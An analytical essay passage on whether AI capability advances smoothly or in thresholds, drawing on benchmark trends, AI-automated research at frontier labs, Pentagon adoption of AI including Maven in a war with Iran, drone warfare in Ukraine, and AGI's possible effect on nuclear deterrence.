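Something similar happened in mathematics on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% the following spring, and Fable 5 reached 88% in June. Over the same seven months, Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by 12 or 13 points, which is fast but far less abrupt.

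Mathematical ability itself may still have risen steadily. Under Epoch's formula, when capability climbs steadily, the score on any one test rises slowly at first, then quickly as the model's ability passes the difficulty of most of the problems, and then levels off. Whether ability jumped or rose steadily, the effect is much the same for someone who needs the problems solved, which supports the mission-by-mission view more than the threshold view.

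Smooth totals can also hide a change in where progress comes from. Companies first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared this loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

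In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's figures for its own models show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced this pattern, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. If the pattern is real, the overall index kept rising while pretraining stalled because of gains from reasoning training. It may have risen faster in late 2026 because pretraining and reasoning training were improving at the same time.

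The growth of a total can speed up even when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic made up an increasing share of the revenue.

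### The length of tasks AI can finish

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures, and finds the length of task at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The tasks are mostly in software. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

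| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On this measure, steady progress means doubling at regular intervals. METR originally found that the length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or roughly tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reasoning training will by then take up too much of companies' computing budgets to keep expanding so quickly.

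The result for Opus 4.6 is much less precise than it looks, because METR's range is 5 to 66 hours. Growth from GPT-5's 3 hours to the bottom of that range would mean a doubling every eight months, which is slower than the original trend, while growth to the top would mean a doubling every six weeks. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limits. METR (2026) also acknowledges that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

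Opus 4.6 is also far behind the frontier now, scoring 19 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. If tenfold yearly growth had continued, the best models of November 2026 would manage tasks that take nearly 70 hours. That figure is an extrapolation from one very uncertain measurement, and evidence from real research work points to more modest capabilities.

### How much AI research AI now does

The threshold view depends most on AI research, because the feedback is supposed to start there. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. So OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on work that researchers actually give them, at tasks much shorter than the 12 hours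 METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Real tasks are often vaguer than test tasks, and they depend on other people's code.

The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so part of the gain may not come from better AI.

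In the six months before OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work. By November, the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent, and one credited it with important insights.

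Using a different measure, Anthropic estimated that since August 2026 its model Claude had been leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and taking some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

All this measures how much work AI does. It is harder to establish whether AI models are improving faster as a result. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, METR's researchers thought the true figure was about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

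METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR also noted that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

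Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI's own version of the index also shows a much smaller change, with a pace of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 against Epoch's 14, according to the Russian report. Anthropic may have sped up partly because it was catching up, since its best model was 3 points behind the leader on Epoch's index in November 2025.

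Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a much bigger effect than METR found (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered this very weak evidence because it came from quick, informal polls. Even if every answer were accurate, the company as a whole would probably speed up by less, because of bottlenecks such as computing power. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's statement that its people were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree.

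A doubling is roughly what Aschenbrenner's more cautious timetable predicted for this stage. The tenfold speed-up that he expects later would require something more.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a simple equation for research that builds on itself. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of computers, and let L be the amount of research labour. The rate at which the software improves is

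dA/dt = A^(1−b) L^k

Here k measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If k were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. A lower value allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The parameter b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more research labour from the same computers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of the software, which is proportional to

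A^(k − b)

If k is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If k and b are equal, the software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If k is smaller, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

Two cases show how much depends on this. In both, the software takes 12 months to double for the first time. In the first case, k is 0.8 and b is 0.5, and in the second, k is 0.5 and b is 0.8.

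| | k = 0.8, b = 0.5 | k = 0.5, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10 months | 15 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 28 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 weeks | 8 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | Under 5 years | About 30 years |

The two cases differ by only a few months at the second doubling, when a government might still have time to react. In the first case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within five and a half years, so some physical limit would stop the process before then.

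Nobody has measured k and b directly for research done entirely by AI. Researchers instead estimate the ratio of k to b from the history of software, and feedback accelerates if the ratio is above 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho set out the methods and found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean that the feedback fades. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. They conclude that full automation would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and give about a 20% chance of more than ten years in one. Aschenbrenner, as well as Hendrycks and colleagues, describe a decade of progress in a year, which is therefore possible but unlikely on this model.

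METR's finding at Anthropic cannot settle the question. AI was mostly assisting people there, so research labour could rise quickly just because staff were learning to use agents, whatever the values of k and b. The effect of k and b would be clearer after that one-off gain had ended.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

The equation leaves out the computers on which researchers test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, L^k becomes (√L × √C)^k, where C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays fixed, the exponent on L falls from k to k/2, so extra AI researchers add less, and progress accelerates only if k/2 is larger than b. In the accelerating case above, k/2 is 0.4 and b is 0.5, so progress would now slow down.

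The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. C then effectively rises with A, and the original condition holds again. This reply works only if small experiments reliably show what will happen in large models. If researchers have to test every idea at full size, and the full size keeps growing, better software will not let them run many more tests.

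Kaplan's essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offers evidence for both sides. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If so, progress depends less on ever-larger training runs than many people thought. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may need to run an enormous number of experiments to discover how to train a good model with less computing power.

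OpenAI's staff also seem to be shorter of computing power than of people. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the typical answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as agents remove other obstacles. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

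### Fast progress and sudden progress

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, but their surprise does not by itself show that it advanced in a jump. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

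But the size of a surprise depends on what people expected, while the size of a jump depends on the earlier trend, so the same fairly smooth curve can surprise one person much more than another. In September 2024, someone who extended the old trend on Epoch's index would have predicted a score of about 146 for November 2026, which was about 27 points too low. Someone who guessed that progress had just sped up to 14 points a year would have predicted 168, which was 6 points too low. People can also expect a jump. The physicists who built the atomic bomb expected an enormous explosion, and it was still one of the largest jumps on record.

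So the forecasters' failure is evidence that AI is advancing fast, but little evidence that it advances in leaps. Fast progress could still leave an armed force unprepared, even without leaps. If it had based its plans in 2024 on the old rate of progress, it would now face AI more than four years ahead of schedule, and no single model release would have made it clear that the plans needed to be redone.

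## How fast armed forces turn better AI into fighting power

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his AI office to get the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, to keep up with AI's rapid improvement. He wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

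ChatGPT took much longer. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil hub (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Staff could first use it on 31 August, 203 days later, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Bringing in a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model from an approved one, so later versions may arrive faster. But even on 31 August, ChatGPT was available on GenAI.mil only for unclassified work such as planning documents and administration, which is far from helping to win a battle (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

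### From release to the battlefield

A model must go through several more steps before it makes an armed force stronger. One is a security approval, in which an official accepts the risk of running it on a military network. Much of this is paperwork, and the Pentagon has been testing AI agents that write some of it, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive the department's own rules, but not those Congress has written into law.

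Secret and top-secret work happens on separate networks that need their own computers. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, says the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres. AI could help design them, but people would still have to build them and supply the electricity.

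The model also needs data. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and other supplies for the armed forces, is still trying to replace a patchwork of records with a single reliable source, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). AI is good at cleaning up such records, but the offices that own the data have to agree to share it.

Testing takes time because rare failures are hard to rule out. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its testers can be about 95% sure that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A computer could run that many simulations overnight, but simulations help only if they closely resemble the real world, and no country could afford to fire 3,000 large missiles as a test. US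 law also bars a major weapons programme from full-rate production until it has gone through realistic operational tests.

After that, people have to learn to use the system, and commanders have to change their plans to take advantage of it. If the new plans need more drones or missiles, factories have to make them.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Paperwork and checking code | An official's decision to accept the risk, legal requirements |
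| Classified networks | Design and setting up software | Building secure data centres, vetting staff |
| Data links | Cleaning data, writing connecting software | Permission to share, fitting radios to old equipment |
| Testing | Simulation and analysis | Live trials, tests that the law requires |
| Training | Individual teaching | Large units practising together |
| New plans | Drafting and wargaming | Commanders' agreement, full-scale exercises |
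| Production | Design and scheduling | Factories, materials, skilled workers |

Suppose a new weapon takes six years to reach the front, with three years of desk work and three of live testing, exercises and construction. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the total falls to about 3.3 years. Even if AI did it instantly, the weapon would still take three years. A cyber operation has much less to build. If it takes a year to prepare and 11 months of that is desk work, the same tenfold speedup would cut the total to about two months. So the speed of adoption depends heavily on the mission, and AI could bring the fastest change to missions that can use equipment a country already owns.

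### Tanks and aircraft carriers

Britain introduced both the tank and the flat-decked aircraft carrier, but other countries were the first to win great victories with them.

| | Tanks | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| First in service | British army, September 1916 | HMS *Argus*, September 1918 |
| New kind of formation | First German panzer divisions, October 1935 | Japan's First Air Fleet, April 1941 |
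| Decisive use | Fall of France, May–June 1940 | Pearl Harbor, December 1941, and Midway, June 1942 |
| Time from first service | About 24 years | About 23 years |
| Time from new formation | Under 5 years | 8 months |

In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and the best French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns than most German ones. But France had spread many of its tanks among the infantry, and most of them had no radio. Germany put its tanks in ten panzer divisions, each with its own infantry, engineers and artillery, and gave nearly every tank a radio so that the whole division could change direction quickly. German troops crossed the river Meuse on 13 May, and their tanks reached the English Channel a week later. They also succeeded because the Allies had sent their best mobile forces into Belgium, away from the main German attack.

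Aircraft carriers followed a similar pattern. Britain had seven in September 1939, more than either the United States or Japan, but only about 230 front-line naval aircraft. For most of the interwar period, the Royal Air Force had controlled the navy's aircraft and had put its own bombers and fighters first. The US Navy had run its own aviation since 1921. Wargames at its Naval War College suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, an officer who had taken part in them, then roughly tripled the number of aircraft on the first American carrier, to 42, largely by drilling the crew to move planes around the deck faster.

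These cases suggest that two countries with similar AI could get very different results from it, but armed forces probably need less time to reorganise than the gap of more than 20 years suggests. Early tanks broke down constantly, and the aircraft of 1918 could not carry a bomb big enough to sink a battleship. Money was short in peacetime, and a treaty banned Germany from having tanks. Once the machines were good enough and a government badly wanted to use them, the reorganisation took five years in one case and eight months in the other. The American wargames also give some support to the idea that AI could speed up adoption, because the navy learned from them how to use carriers before it had any good enough to fight with.

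Opponents adapted too. At Kursk in July 1943, Soviet mines, trenches and anti-tank guns stopped a huge German armoured attack in less than two weeks.

### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon's adoption of AI looks very fast when measured by how many people have logged in. Mazol said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. GenAI.mil had passed a million users by February 2026, two months after its launch. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

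That same week, a top Pentagon official said GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The 1.7 million and 2 million figures cannot both count distinct people. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, had also given the 1.7 million figure almost three months earlier, so either growth had stopped or officials were repeating an old number.

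The Pentagon also made using GenAI.mil mandatory, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), so the number of users partly reflects compliance. One official told staff not to bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Early users mostly praised GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, and some doubted that it would ever do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

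In May 2026 the Pentagon set up a task force to extend its use of generative AI beyond office work. The task force began as a 180-day pilot that sends technical experts to live and work with operational units (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, the team built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for security officials at the football World Cup, cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

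Those savings are large, but Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, gave both figures in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. They measure time saved on particular tasks, and a division that writes reports 13 times faster may not fight any better. To show a military effect, the task force would need to find out what the soldiers did with the extra 85 hours and whether it would have made a difference against an enemy.

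### Classified networks and the dispute with Anthropic

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle soon became the eighth (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Almost five months later, Mazol was still writing that the department was going to spread these models more widely to secret and top-secret networks.

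Anthropic was not on the list, although the armed forces already relied on its model Claude. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and to remove them within six months. Hours later, the United States began bombing Iran with the help of a targeting system with Claude built into it, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

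The dispute went to court after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California court rejected one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one at the end of September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

A disagreement over contract terms can therefore take a working model away from an armed force in the middle of a war, however capable the model is. But the Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September and had switched the targeting system months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the armed forces can swap one frontier model for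 another within months during a war, a much better model could presumably reach the same users just as fast. That supports the threshold view, because much of the slow work of connecting data and training staff only has to be done once.

### What AI targeting achieved in Iran

The targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, suggests targets and offers commanders ways to strike them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). US forces were using its algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by the end of 2017, so more than eight years passed between its first use in the field and its first large war.

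The war then sped up adoption. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley says Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, put the total at more than 12,000.

These totals are weak evidence of what AI added. In 2003, before Maven existed, the US Air Force counted nearly 20,000 aim points struck in about a month during the invasion of Iraq. The figures are not directly comparable, because one target can have several aim points and many of the 2003 aim points were troops in the open. Still, a rich country with enough aircraft and bombs could evidently strike at a very high rate without modern AI.

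Maven may have made more difference to how many people were needed to plan the strikes. In exercises, 20 soldiers using it did work that had taken about 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq, and the time needed to deliver targeting information fell from 12 hours to under a minute, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. The staffing comparison seems to come from a 2024 CSET study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. That comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the units in the exercise had no enemy trying to deceive or jam them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven was performing against Iran.

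Faster targeting did not bring victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a ceasefire took effect on 7 April, but that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military success. In the chain from model to political result, AI probably improved adoption and some missions without producing the result the United States wanted.

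Speed may also have made mistakes worse. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but media reports cite officials who confirmed US involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, argues that AI can repeat people's false assumptions faster, and that checking the results afterwards matters most. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still secret, so their effect is hard to judge.

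### Running short of missiles

Munitions production turned out to be a harder limit than targeting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concludes that the problem in restoring US stocks is time rather than money. It estimates that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in 38 days of war with Iran, after buying an average of 86 a year over the previous decade. At that rate, replacing them would take almost 12 years. CSIS expects production to rise and stocks to recover in 2030 or 2031, according to Military Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* (2026). It also estimates that US forces used up to 290 THAAD missile-defence interceptors and will not have replaced them before mid-2029.

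The Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and a lack of interceptors reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The White House denies that there is a munitions shortage. Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) reports that in November CSIS still found a few types of munition critically short.

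Better targeting can even make an army run out of missiles sooner. If an army has 3,000 missiles and fires one at each of the 50 targets it finds a day, its missiles last 60 days. If AI doubles the number of targets it finds, they last 30. The army gains if the war ends within those 30 days, or if AI picks targets so well that fewer strikes are enough. Otherwise it has to fight the rest of the war without missiles.

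AI could help factories by redesigning weapons to be easier to make and by predicting which parts will run short. The Defense Logistics Agency says some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, and it hopes that better forecasts will let it order them earlier. Ordering earlier would save a lot of time if a country expected a war, but it would help much less if the country wanted to fight three months after building AGI.

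### Hit rates and countermeasures in Ukraine

The evidence of an effect in battle is clearer in Ukraine. Small explosive drones that a pilot steers through a video link often fail because jamming cuts the link just before they arrive. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60–80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, but that small drones still accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

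AI can help by taking over the last stretch of a drone's flight, after the pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures are rough estimates, not results from a controlled trial. If they are about right, a unit needs one or two drones for each successful strike instead of about seven, so the same number of drones would produce about five times as many hits. This gain would come from a small piece of software and does not require anything like AGI.

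Both sides also got around jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a long, thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. It limits the drone's range and movement, but because both sides had this alternative, AI guidance gave less of an advantage than it would have against an enemy without one. Both sides also protected vehicles with cages, hung nets over roads and attacked each other's drone pilots.

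Countermeasures can quickly destroy an advantage. The American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks Russian jamming had cut this to 6%, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024. A weapon's hit rate in the first weeks of a war may therefore be a poor guide to its hit rate months later. Excalibur does not rely on AI, however, so its failure does not show that jamming would defeat an AI weapon as easily.

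### Whether AI agents could do the integration themselves

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on assimilation, his word for adoption, and less on the technology itself. He compared an armed force that cannot adopt AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Danzig gave his reasons in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. In business, new companies replace old ones that fail to adapt, but a country has only one navy and must reform it. The army favours land warfare and the navy favours ships, so cyber operations, which have no service of their own, get too little money, and the people who run them get too few promotions. Danzig thinks officers cannot fix this alone and need determined civilian leaders to work with them.

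Danzig also warns against waiting for AGI. When he pressed the armed forces to vaccinate troops against anthrax in the 1990s, some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat, which was a fantasy. He thinks AI could transform society within a decade about as much as the rise of markets did over two centuries, and that whoever first uses it to repair or attack software will gain a significant but "perishable" advantage.

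Danzig's experience gives some support to the threshold view's reply that capable agents could do most of the assimilating. He spent six months writing a paper on AI and cybersecurity. As he was finishing it, a colleague sent him a paper on a related subject that an AI model had written in about six minutes. He thought his own was better but "not in a different league". If AI can come close to the work of a former Navy Secretary, it can probably also do much of the desk work of adoption.

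It is harder to know whether armed forces would give a more capable AI the access it needs. One US official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox or connect to other software. This is one person's estimate, but it compares the same person in both settings, so the twelvefold difference comes from the tools and what they are allowed to do. A more intelligent model with the same restrictions might leave much of that difference in place.

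The more useful AI agents become, the greater the disadvantage to an armed force of barring them, especially if a rival has allowed them. Better AI could therefore speed up its own adoption by making people willing to allow more, even if they still make the decision.

Some of the restrictions exist for good reasons. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave the example of an AI agent with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asks the agent which units will have trouble over the next two months, its answer is a list of the army's weak points, which none of the original files contained. An enemy who broke into such an agent might learn more than from years of ordinary spying, so an armed force that quickly gave agents wide access could expose its own secrets.

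Danzig's claim would look stronger if two armed forces with the same AI models and similar budgets performed very differently in exercises, as France and Germany did with their tanks. It would also look stronger if each new generation of models took as long as the last to come into routine use. The reply would look stronger if that delay kept shrinking without more human experts to help, or if a country with little experience of military AI built something as good as Maven in one year instead of eight.

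The Pentagon's 30-day deadline would be a useful measure if officials counted the days until units used a new model in realistic exercises, not just until people could log in. A better test would have the same brigade fight the same exercise with and without AI agents, against an opponent free to use jamming and deception. Independent observers would record targets hit, time taken and losses.

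## Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could bomb more than 12,000 targets there without risking a nuclear attack on an American city. North Korea's economy is much smaller than Iran's, but its nuclear weapons make it far more dangerous to attack. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon notes that North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7% as many as the United States. Before 1945, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power, but North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself.

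Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decided the winner. A conflict between two nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can keep bidding and may outbid a stronger opponent that cares less about the result.

Even if AGI gave a state superb drones and an enormous economy, the state might still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument in an interview published by the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy noted that the American and South Korean economies are together about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have little power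 to make North Korea concede on the issues it cares about most. An AI lead could give a state absolute power over its rivals only if it also took away their ability to retaliate.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, because few leaders would risk their own cities over a minor border dispute. Fearon accepts that the first state to make good use of AGI in battle might take marginal territory from a nuclear power or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Such a state could gain a great deal without being able to impose its will on every other country.

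### Three ways to disarm a nuclear rival

A secure second strike requires only that enough weapons survive a nuclear attack to do damage in return that the attacker would find unacceptable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat it:

1. **Destroy the weapons:** find every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and bomber, and hit them all at almost the same moment.
2. **Disable command and control:** break the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces.
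3. **Intercept the missiles:** shoot down whatever the other side manages to launch.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they have collided with other submarines underwater. AI could combine sound recordings, small magnetic disturbances and satellite images of wakes to find patterns that people would miss. The other side could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

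Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that hide in tunnels and under netting. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and Winter-Levy thinks it could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the two countries could enlarge that area by driving the trucks faster, building dummy trucks and covering more roads with netting, none of which requires advanced AI.

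Command networks may be more vulnerable, because AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. But the American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Cutting off a country's leaders also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to launch if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on command networks would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

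Missile defence has under half an hour to pick out warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon thinks a desperate state might also smuggle bombs into enemy territory.

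### Why 99% might not be enough

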